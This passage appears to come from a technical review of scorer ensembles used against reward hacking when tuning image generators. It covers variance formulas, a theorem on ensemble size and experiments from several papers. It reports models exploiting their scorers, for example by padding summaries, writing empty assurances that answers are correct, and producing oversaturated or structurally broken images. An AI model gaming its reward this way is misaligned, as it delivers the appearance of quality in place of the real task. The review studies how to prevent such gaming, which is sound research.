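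Most ensembles for image generators combine scorers that have the same goal but different training data. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, for example, are all meant to predict overall preference, but they were trained on different people's choices about different images. When their scores for an image differ, one scorer may be wrong, or the people behind the data may have had different tastes. The variance of the scores doesn't distinguish between these causes. A developer could separate them by training several copies of each scorer, penalizing differences among the copies, and then weighing the different scorers against one another. Five copies each of four scorers would require running twenty models on every training image, or at least twenty final layers on four shared networks.

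## When should an ensemble resist exploitation, and when should it fail?

An ensemble resists exploitation better than a single scorer only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of four scorers wrongly gives a high score to one bad image in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad image in 10,000 gets a high score from all four. A generator that learns to exploit one scorer then gains little, because the other three seldom share the error. If the four scorers always make the same mistakes, one bad image in ten still gets a high score from all four, and the ensemble is no safer than a single scorer. The scorers in real ensembles share some mistakes but not all, so the protection they give falls between these two cases.

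### How far averaging reduces the error

Write member i's score for an image as R_i = q + e_i, where q is the image's true quality and e_i is the member's error. Suppose that over the images for one prompt every error has mean zero and variance σ², and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum of n errors is the total of all the variances and covariances, which comes to n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the averaged error is

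[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Extra members shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. The table gives the result as a multiple of σ².

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

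With four members, the variance is 0.25σ² if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.70σ² if ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 0.6, doubling the ensemble to eight members would only lower the variance to 0.65σ², and no number of members would bring it below 0.60σ². Four less similar scorers, with ρ = 0.3, would lower it to 0.48σ².

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this formula to models that judge text and restates it as an effective number of members, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four members with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, and adding more at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1.67.

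The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. If they aren't, adding a member can make the average worse. Suppose two scorers have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than the first scorer's variance of 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.8, but a developer has to know how large each scorer's errors are to find those weights.

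### What selection does with the remaining error

Tuning pushes a generator toward images that the ensemble overrates, so even a small remaining error can matter. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which a model generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, the ensemble overrates the selected candidate by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, ignoring any constant error shared by all candidates for the prompt.

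This bound grows slowly with K but never levels off. For a single scorer with σ = 1 and 100 candidates, it is about 3.0. An ensemble of four scorers with independent errors reaches the same bound at 100 million candidates, but with ρ = 0.6 it does so at about 720. The correlated ensemble therefore allows a search over roughly seven times as many candidates for the same risk, and the bound rises above 3.0 if the search continues.

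Tuning a generator differs from picking from a fixed pool because each update changes which images come next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that adapts in this way, provided the errors stay as small as before, whatever the search has already found. That is hard to guarantee for an image generator, because training moves it towards images unlike those the scorers learned from, where both σ and ρ may be higher than on ordinary images.

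### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

The uncertainty-penalized reward is meant to catch errors that averaging misses, but its penalty for disagreement can shrink as the members' errors become more alike, even as the average becomes less reliable. If the errors have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, and the members share the same constant for each prompt, the expected disagreement among n members is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. This and the variance of the averaged error always add up to σ². With four members, the averaged error has a variance of 0.25σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.75σ² at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.6, they are 0.70σ² and 0.30σ².

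No method that uses only the ensemble's scores can fix an error that all its members share. Suppose four scorers all add a point to any image with a blurred background, and people don't care about blur. Their scores are identical to those of four accurate scorers in a world where people do like blurred backgrounds. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any function h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no one can tell from the scores alone how much error the members share.

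Finding an error that all the members share takes outside information, such as people's ratings. Developers often use a held-out scorer instead, but it has errors of its own. If those errors are independent of the members' errors, they look like a mistake that all the members share, and the ensemble appears worse than it is. If the scorer has the same bias as the members, the bias cancels out of the comparison and the ensemble appears better than it is. To fix the first problem, Afrin and Shihab calculate the members' errors against each of two outside measures with independent errors, then take the covariance between the two sets of results. This removes the noise of both measures, but not a bias that they share with the ensemble.

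### A theorem about adding members

The formulas so far describe the scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the model tuned on those scores. The paper is about language models, but the proof uses only the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, which has the same form for images.

Suppose a developer draws n scorers independently from one distribution, for example by repeating the same training run with different random seeds. Let R_n be their average, r̄ the expected reward (the average over infinitely many such scorers) and r\* the true reward. The theorem compares a model tuned on R_n with one tuned on r̄. As n grows, the difference between their expected true rewards shrinks at a rate of at least 1/√n, so four times as many members halve the bound on the gap. The proof has three steps:

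1. Ideal tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by a weight w = exp(R/β)/Z. These weights average one over the reference model's images, so the change in expected true reward equals the covariance between r\* and w over those images.
2. Similar rewards produce similar weights. If r and s are two rewards, the true rewards reached by tuning on each differ by at most C · sd(r\*) · ‖r − s‖. Here sd is the standard deviation, ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the rewards over the reference model's images, and C is a constant that depends on β.
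3. The average of n independent draws lies within about 1/√n of r̄, in units of the typical distance between a single draw and r̄.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write out the last step only for unbiased scorers, where r̄ = r\*, but the same argument works for any r̄. As the ensemble grows, its result approaches that of tuning on r̄, which is the true reward if the scorers are unbiased and a biased reward if they share a bias. In the biased case, extra members only make the outcome more predictable. The shared bias r̄ − r\* produces the floor of ρσ² in the variance formula.

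The guarantee also weakens quickly as the KL penalty shrinks. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the proof gives a worst-case C of exp(2B/β)/β. For B = 1, that is about 7.4 at β = 1 and almost 5 billion at β = 0.1. Two expected rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so at β = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for any ensemble a developer could practically use. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that for weak penalties, which leave the most room for exploitation.

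The theorem assumes independent draws, bounded rewards and the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. A set of public image scorers meets only the assumption of bounded rewards, because pixel values have a limited range and so a fixed network's scores do too.

Public scorers aren't independent draws from one distribution. Many of them build on CLIP, so a weakness in how CLIP represents images can affect several at once. Developers also can't draw more scorers of the same kind, so "as n grows" has no clear meaning for these ensembles. When an ensemble combines scores for aesthetics and text alignment, the average matches the true reward only if people weigh those qualities as the developer did.

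Retrained copies come much closer to meeting the assumption, because different seeds give independent draws once the data and the starting network are fixed. But any bias in the data or the starting network is then part of r̄, and training more copies doesn't remove it.

In practice, tuning doesn't reach the exact optimum either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL distance on two language tasks, and found that GRPO fell well short of it at every distance they tested. Some developers of image generators, including Xue and colleagues, leave out the KL penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

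### Retrained copies on a task with a known answer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles because they think earlier work on language models already established that ensembles help. Much of that work builds on Coste and colleagues, whose combination rules the previous section described. Coste and colleagues needed a true reward to measure exploitation, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgments. They used it to label which answer was better in pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In a second version, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

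They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the small scorers in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers, with n up to 12,500, and leaves the model unchanged. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, trains the model.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final true reward was up to about 30% higher than the typical single copy's with clean labels, and 70 to 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty showed no overoptimization with either kind of label. Ensembles that used the average score overoptimized with noisy labels, and their true reward eventually fell as n increased.

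The larger gain with noisy labels fits the variance formula, since the errors an ensemble can remove are those that differ between copies. With noisy labels, the copies' scores differed much more from the start, probably because each copy had fitted the wrong labels in its own way.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or an uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance.

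Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the copies' scores disagreed during PPO. When they trained on the average score, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With an uncertainty penalty, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. This suggests that training on the average moved the model towards outputs that some copies overrated. Going from three copies to four improved results noticeably, while a fifth added little.

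However, the experiment's design suits ensembles well. The copies learned from the same large scorer that later graded the results, so its scores were correct by definition. When scorers learn from people, every copy can pick up biases from how the annotators judged or which examples they saw. The copies' expected reward was therefore probably unusually close to the true reward in this experiment.

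### Changing the pretraining as well as the seed

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five versions of T5, a language model, from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version as a scorer five times, giving 25 scorers for each task and model size. They compared ensembles of five scorers with different pretraining against ensembles of five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 scorer.

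The 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When one scorer picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Scorers with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave it 2.35. If 2.35 is the fair score, scorers with the same pretraining shared about half of the first scorer's overestimate. This understates the error they share, because all 25 were trained on the same preference data.

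The next table shows how often the judge preferred the best of 64 summaries to an ordinary output of the untuned model.

| Scorer used for selection | Rule | Smallest scorers (220 million parameters) | Largest scorers (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | None | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining | Average | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | Average | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Five, different pretraining | Average − standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |
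| Five, different pretraining | Median | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| Five, different pretraining | Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% |

Pretraining the members differently roughly doubled the benefit of the ensemble, while the rule for combining their scores mattered less. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall, although it slightly beat the average with the smallest scorers. Those scorers may have had larger individual errors, which would make a cautious rule like the minimum more useful. With the largest scorers, even the minimum over differently pretrained members beat the average over members with the same pretraining.

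The limits of ensembles were clearer in reinforcement learning. With the smallest scorers on the summary task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's rating from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single scorer. The rating fell from −0.39 to −1.31 for the average of five scorers with the same pretraining, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the average of five with different pretraining. The differently pretrained ensemble avoided most of the decline, but the model still got worse under the weaker penalty. With larger scorers, the differently pretrained ensembles showed no such decline.

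That judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have missed errors they shared. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons using PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen the data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single scorers, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more exploitation under reinforcement learning.

The researchers also looked for changes in the text that every member rewarded:

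- **Lists:** About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones. After training on the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were.
- **Length and copying:** Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries.
- **Missing detail:** A model tuned for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has less to get wrong.

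The members of each ensemble had different pretraining, and the model exploited them anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members can disagree usefully near their training data and still extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. A slight preference in the data, such as for longer summaries, then becomes a reward for ever more of that feature. Ensembles also helped least on the factual-accuracy task, possibly because writing less was an easy way to score well with every member.

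### Later evidence from language models

Later studies support the finding that ensembles reduce exploitation of individual scorers' errors. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three small output layers to one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. Under PPO, this resisted overoptimisation better than a single scorer and about as well as three complete scorers, while using less memory and training time than the three. The test used only one dataset and fairly small models, and the three complete scorers started from the same fine-tuned language model. The result therefore supports replacing retrained copies with extra output layers, but it is not evidence that extra layers could replace scorers with different pretraining.

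Surprisingly, training a model more cautiously before optimizing it against an ensemble can increase the damage from exploitation. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first tuned a language model on a fixed set of preferences with Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate scorer and has its own β. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model. They then trained it further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of a three-member ensemble. As β went from 0.31 to 1.0 to 2.38, their measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and disagreement within the ensemble rose slightly.

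If this held for images, keeping a generator close to its reference model early on could make later tuning on an ensemble riskier. But the evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three settings, and the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the two stages changed together. They attribute the effect to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, yet the measured entropy was almost the same in all three cases, and the proof in their appendix implies that a higher β preserves more entropy.

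The damage measure is also unstable when a starting reward is close to zero, because it divides each reward by its starting value. It then subtracts the true reward from the ensemble's and counts any negative difference as zero damage. In the low-β run, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting value close to zero. The run may therefore have looked safe mainly because of the division.

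The clearest challenge to ensembles comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). They trained a language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was an evaluator's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the real answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write empty assurances that it must be correct.

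Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). These had much less in common than retrained copies do. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. Averaging log-probabilities is a fairly cautious rule, since one evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability near zero lowers the average sharply. The exploit still worked because most of the evaluators gave the same empty reasoning high scores. The training loss had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding one to the ensemble would have prevented the collapse, as it did for Coste and colleagues.

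Outside information did help. In the version with a single evaluator, showing it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it 1% left only a slight decline. Image tuning has an equivalent for some properties, because people can count the objects in a picture or check their colours. Visual appeal has no correct answer to check against, and the nearest substitute is new human ratings of the tuned generator's current images.

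## Does adding scorers together stop exploitation in image generators?

The experiments in the previous section used language models, mostly with ensembles whose members all measured the same thing. Developers of image generators often add together scorers that measure different things, such as how good an image looks and how well it matches the prompt. In the experiments so far, this usually stops a generator from sacrificing one of those qualities for the other. It doesn't stop the generator from exploiting faults that no scorer penalizes.

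### HPS, an object detector, and both together

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned Janus-Pro, which is an autoregressive generator, not a diffusion model. It builds an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS alone, the Grounding DINO object detector alone, HPS and the detector together, and an alignment scorer. The alignment scorer is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. For this kind of reward, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" (*IRIS*, 2025).

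During training, Hong and colleagues tracked eight existing scorers, most of which were not part of the reward. Each reward used alone raised its own score and those of similar scorers, while others fell. Using HPS as the reward raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and alignment scores. Using the detector or the alignment scorer had the opposite effect and also lowered DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that rates both quality and match with the prompt) did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

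Training on HPS and the detector together gave smaller but steadier improvements. The HPS-only run began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so the researchers cut its curves off there. They didn't cut off the combined run's curves, so the detector seems to have prevented or at least delayed the collapse.

Each reward biased the images differently. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and the alignment scorer led to simple, rather flat scenes with the objects in the middle. The images from the combined run were still oversaturated.

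Hong and colleagues tested the finished generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score weights these ratings 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows every rating for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, but only the overall score for the 7-billion-parameter version.

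| Reward | Consistency (1B) | Realism (1B) | Aesthetic (1B) | Overall (1B) | Overall (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| Alignment scorer | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 | 0.516 |
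| T2I-R1 (four scorers) | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.392 | 0.516 |

The last row uses the reward from *T2I-R1* (2025), which combines HPS, an object detector, a question-answering model and the alignment scorer. Before training, a language model extracts the objects and their attributes from each prompt. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the detector checks for a dog and a cat, the question-answering model gets "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?" as separate questions, and the alignment scorer gets the whole prompt. Three of the four scorers therefore measure how well the image matches the prompt.

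With the smaller generator, every reward, even HPS alone, improved all of GPT-4o's ratings over those of the untuned model. Adding the detector to HPS raised the overall score by a modest 0.020, and the alignment scorer alone came within 0.009 of HPS and the detector together.

The evidence for combining scorers is stronger in the larger generator. Tuning with HPS alone raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered both consistency and realism, leaving it worse overall than before. Tuning with the detector alone made almost no difference. Using both improved all three ratings and raised the overall score by 0.048.

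### A fault that the scorers miss

Training with each of the four rewards also produced images with broken structure, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had a visible defect. They checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half correct.

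| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

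HPS did about as well as guessing, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. The detector was right on 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it gave both images the same score in the other 143.

These results help explain why adding the detector to HPS did so little about defects. When the detector gives two images the same score, HPS alone determines which one gets the higher total. Suppose the detector determined the outcome for every pair where its scores differed, and HPS ranked 53% of the remaining pairs correctly. The combined reward would then score the clean image higher only about 60% of the time. This can happen even if the two scorers share no bias, because HPS is close to random on defects and the detector usually gives both images the same score.

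Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for this fault, called ArtifactReward. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to say whether an image contains unrealistic defects, and the score is the probability of "no". They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. A program analysed wrong answers, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

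ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. That figure may slightly overstate its accuracy, since the researchers tuned it on the same kind of curated images. None of the original rewards had meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score during training.

Adding ArtifactReward improved the overall WISE score for all five rewards on both sizes of generator. For the smaller generator trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576 and the overall score from 0.359 to 0.380. Adding it to the alignment scorer gave an overall score of 0.396, so two scorers that covered different faults did slightly better than the four in the T2I-R1 reward, which mostly measured how well images matched the prompt.

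Adding ArtifactReward lowered aesthetic quality wherever HPS was part of the reward. For the smaller generator, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547 with HPS, from 0.596 to 0.521 with HPS and the detector, and from 0.568 to 0.520 with the T2I-R1 reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour, in which case some of the loss may be welcome. Whether the overall score improves can depend on how WISE weights its ratings. For the larger generator trained on HPS and the detector, adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.077 and lowered aesthetic quality by 0.088, but the overall score still rose slightly because WISE gives realism twice the weight of aesthetic quality.

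The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds results from EvalAlign, a benchmark that rates, among other things, how faithful an image's content is to reality. On this rating, the smaller generator scored 0.764 before tuning, 0.757 after tuning with HPS, 0.783 with the detector and 0.784 with both. Combining HPS and the detector was therefore almost no better than using the detector alone. HPS with ArtifactReward scored 0.930.

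Hong and colleagues did not measure diversity, so their experiments can't show whether combining HPS with the detector made the images more or less varied. In a poster on the same work, they list lower diversity as a side effect of the detector and the alignment scorer, but that comes from looking at sample images.

### Weighted sums in diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models show a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone and on HPS-v2.1 with CLIPScore, normalizing the two scores separately and weighting them equally. Training on HPS alone lowered accuracy on GenEval, the object test, from 0.659 to 0.561, while training on both scores raised it to 0.687. Neither reward included GenEval, which relies mainly on an object detector, so CLIP's errors are unlikely to explain the gain.

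The other held-out measure, a Pick-a-Pic preference score, did not reflect this difference. It rose from 0.224 to 0.230 with HPS alone and to 0.228 with both scorers, so a developer who looked only at this score would have chosen the generator that was much worse at drawing the requested objects.

Training on HPS alone also gave images an unnatural, "oily" look, which adding CLIPScore reduced. Hong and colleagues saw similar oversaturation in Janus-Pro, so the look probably comes from HPS rather than the type of generator.

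Adding CLIPScore brought no such benefit on the older and weaker Stable Diffusion v1.4. HPS alone raised the GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521, so there was no drop for CLIPScore to prevent. Using both scorers raised it to 0.522.

Part of the benefit on FLUX may come from optimizing HPS less. The HPS score rose by 0.068 when FLUX trained on HPS alone, but by only 0.039 when it also trained on CLIPScore. If the HPS-only run had stopped at the same HPS score as the combined run, it might have lost less accuracy on GenEval. Stopping early less convincingly explains why the combined run ended with higher GenEval accuracy than the untuned generator.

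*MixGRPO* (2025) repeated the comparison on FLUX with three held-out scorers, again giving the two training scorers equal weight. Its training method is a faster variant of GRPO that adds fresh noise in only a few neighbouring denoising steps and trains only on those. During training, this window moves from the noisy early steps to the later ones.

| Training method | Reward | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | UnifiedReward (held out) |
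|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | None | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.227 | 1.141 | 3.270 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.228 | 1.314 | 3.377 |
| MixGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.228 | 1.396 | 3.370 |
| MixGRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.229 | 1.416 | 3.430 |

Adding CLIPScore raised every held-out score under both DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, though the changes in PickScore were tiny. Changing the training method raised ImageReward more than adding the scorer did. With HPS as the only scorer, switching from DanceGRPO to MixGRPO raised ImageReward by 0.255, while adding CLIPScore raised it by 0.173 under DanceGRPO and 0.020 under MixGRPO.

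The paper takes the higher held-out scores as a sign that MixGRPO isn't relying on exploitation, but notes in its limitations section that GRPO is still prone to reward hacking, particularly late in training.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) combined more rewards to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its method adds noise to finished images, then trains the generator to denoise towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. It gave equal weights to PickScore (divided by 26), CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. In some stages, it added either GenEval or a reward for rendering text accurately, each with its own set of prompts. For comparison, it also trained on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore separately.

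All of these runs started from the generator without guidance. Guidance is a sampling technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. The generator makes poor images without it, so the table also includes the untuned generator with guidance.

| Reward | Iterations | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
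| None, without guidance | 0 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| None, with guidance | 0 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| GenEval | 1,000 | 5.33 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
| Text accuracy | 150 | 5.19 | 0.37 | 2.81 |
| PickScore | 2,000 | 6.17 | 1.29 | 3.40 |
| All five rewards, in stages | 1,700 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

No run trained on the three scorers in this table. Training on GenEval or text accuracy alone left all three scores below those of the untuned generator with guidance. The five-reward run avoided this and still reached 94% on GenEval and 91% on text accuracy.

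The five-reward run and the PickScore run trained for similar numbers of iterations. The five-reward run scored higher on ImageReward and UnifiedReward and slightly lower on the aesthetic score. But it generated its training images with 40 denoising steps, while the single-reward runs used 10, so it trained on better images and used much more compute.

ImageReward and UnifiedReward also learned from human preferences, as did PickScore and HPSv2.1, so they may have missed some exploitation.

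None of these three papers reports diversity for its weighted-sum runs. Newer work mostly compares training methods and varies the rewards only as a secondary test. *AdaGRPO* (2026) tests its method with HPS-v3 alone and with HPS-v3 and CLIP. *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026) trains FLUX on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and the LAION aesthetic predictor, and holds out PickScore and ImageReward. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) does measure diversity on FLUX, but its main comparison uses one reward at a time, with equal-weight runs on HPS-v2.1, ImageReward and PickScore as a supplementary experiment.

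### Different purposes or near-duplicates

Adding CLIPScore to HPS rewards the generator for continuing to follow the prompt, while adding PickScore mainly provides a second estimate of what people prefer. Researchers often call both "multi-reward training", and few papers compare them directly.

In Hong and colleagues' results, adding the detector to HPS raised the larger generator's overall WISE score by 0.065. The T2I-R1 reward, which adds two more scorers that measure the match with the prompt, gave the same score. For the smaller generator, the detector added 0.020 and the two further scorers another 0.013. The comparison is rough because the T2I-R1 method also trains the generator to reason about the image before making it, so those runs may differ in more than the reward.

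*MixGRPO* offers another rough comparison. For its main experiment on FLUX, the paper lists four preference scorers: HPS-v2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. That run scored 3.419 on UnifiedReward. The run trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore scored 3.430 without training on UnifiedReward. The difference is too small to favour either combination, but it suggests that using four preference scorers had little benefit here over using one with CLIPScore.

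The most relevant test that trained on each reward equally comes from Ban and colleagues, whose reward combines a preference scorer with checks on image content. They trained FLUX.2 for 150 epochs on each of several rewards and kept the best of five checkpoints from each run. Two language models then compared images from the tuned and untuned generators for 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often each language model chose the tuned generator.

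| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| DiffusionNFT recipe: PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, plus GenEval and text accuracy in some stages | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness (share of requested content that appears) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore and faithfulness | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| PickScore, faithfulness and restrictions | 58.1% | 61.1% |

Both judges rated the DiffusionNFT recipe well below PickScore alone, although the recipe includes PickScore. Adding the faithfulness check to PickScore produced a large gain according to Gemini and a small one according to GPT-5.4, even though training on that check alone gave poor results. When the researchers' own preference scorer replaced PickScore, adding the faithfulness check raised Gemini's figure from 50.7% to 58.9% and GPT-5.4's from 41.7% to 55.7%.

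This is evidence against relying on near-duplicate scorers, but it isn't a clean test. The DiffusionNFT recipe uses different prompts in two of its five stages, CLIPScore is not a preference scorer, and each figure again comes from a single training run.

The recipe's poor result is still surprising, given how well it did in *DiffusionNFT*'s own experiments. One possible reason is that *DiffusionNFT* started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, which makes such poor images that almost any sensible reward improves it, whereas FLUX.2 is already a strong generator. Another is that *DiffusionNFT* evaluated its images with scorers similar to the ones it trained on, while Ban and colleagues used general-purpose language models. If the scorers share errors, only an evaluation with the language models would be likely to reveal them.

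The generator can also exploit the added scorer. With only the preference and faithfulness terms, Ban and colleagues' generator sometimes added objects that made the requested content easier to recognize. When a prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. The restrictions term discourages such additions, but it didn't stop the garbled text and photorealistic drift that the researchers' veto targets.

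Ban and colleagues also tested the results on a public leaderboard where visitors vote between images from two unnamed generators. FLUX.2 had a rating of 1,133 before tuning and 1,190 after training on the three terms without the veto. Under the usual Elo formula, the tuned generator would win about 58% of direct comparisons with the original. The researchers' preference scorer learned from about 5 million votes on the same site, so the result shows that the training suited these voters' tastes. They didn't enter a generator trained on a single reward, so the votes aren't evidence of how much of the improvement came from combining scorers.

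## Do worst-case and uncertainty-penalized rewards work better for images?

Worst-case and uncertainty-penalized rewards seem to help against exploitation, but the evidence is limited. Few researchers have trained an image generator on either kind of reward, and most of them changed something else at the same time. These rewards generally reduced or delayed exploitation compared with training on one scorer. Whether they work better than a plain average of the same scorers is mostly untested.

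There seems to be no published experiment that trains an image generator on the lowest of its PickScore, HPS and ImageReward scores, although all three reward models are public and meant to predict overall preference. Researchers add such scores together instead. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore weights of 1, 5, 0.05 and 1. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) weights CLIP, HPSv2.1 and the GenEval reward equally.

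Taking the minimum of the raw scores wouldn't work because the scorers use different scales. Typical values are about 0.22 for PickScore, 0.29 for HPSv2.1 and 1 for ImageReward, so PickScore is nearly always the lowest unless ImageReward rates the image badly. A developer would first have to rescale the scores and, for each prompt, remove the arbitrary constant in each scorer's output.

### The lowest of four retrained copies

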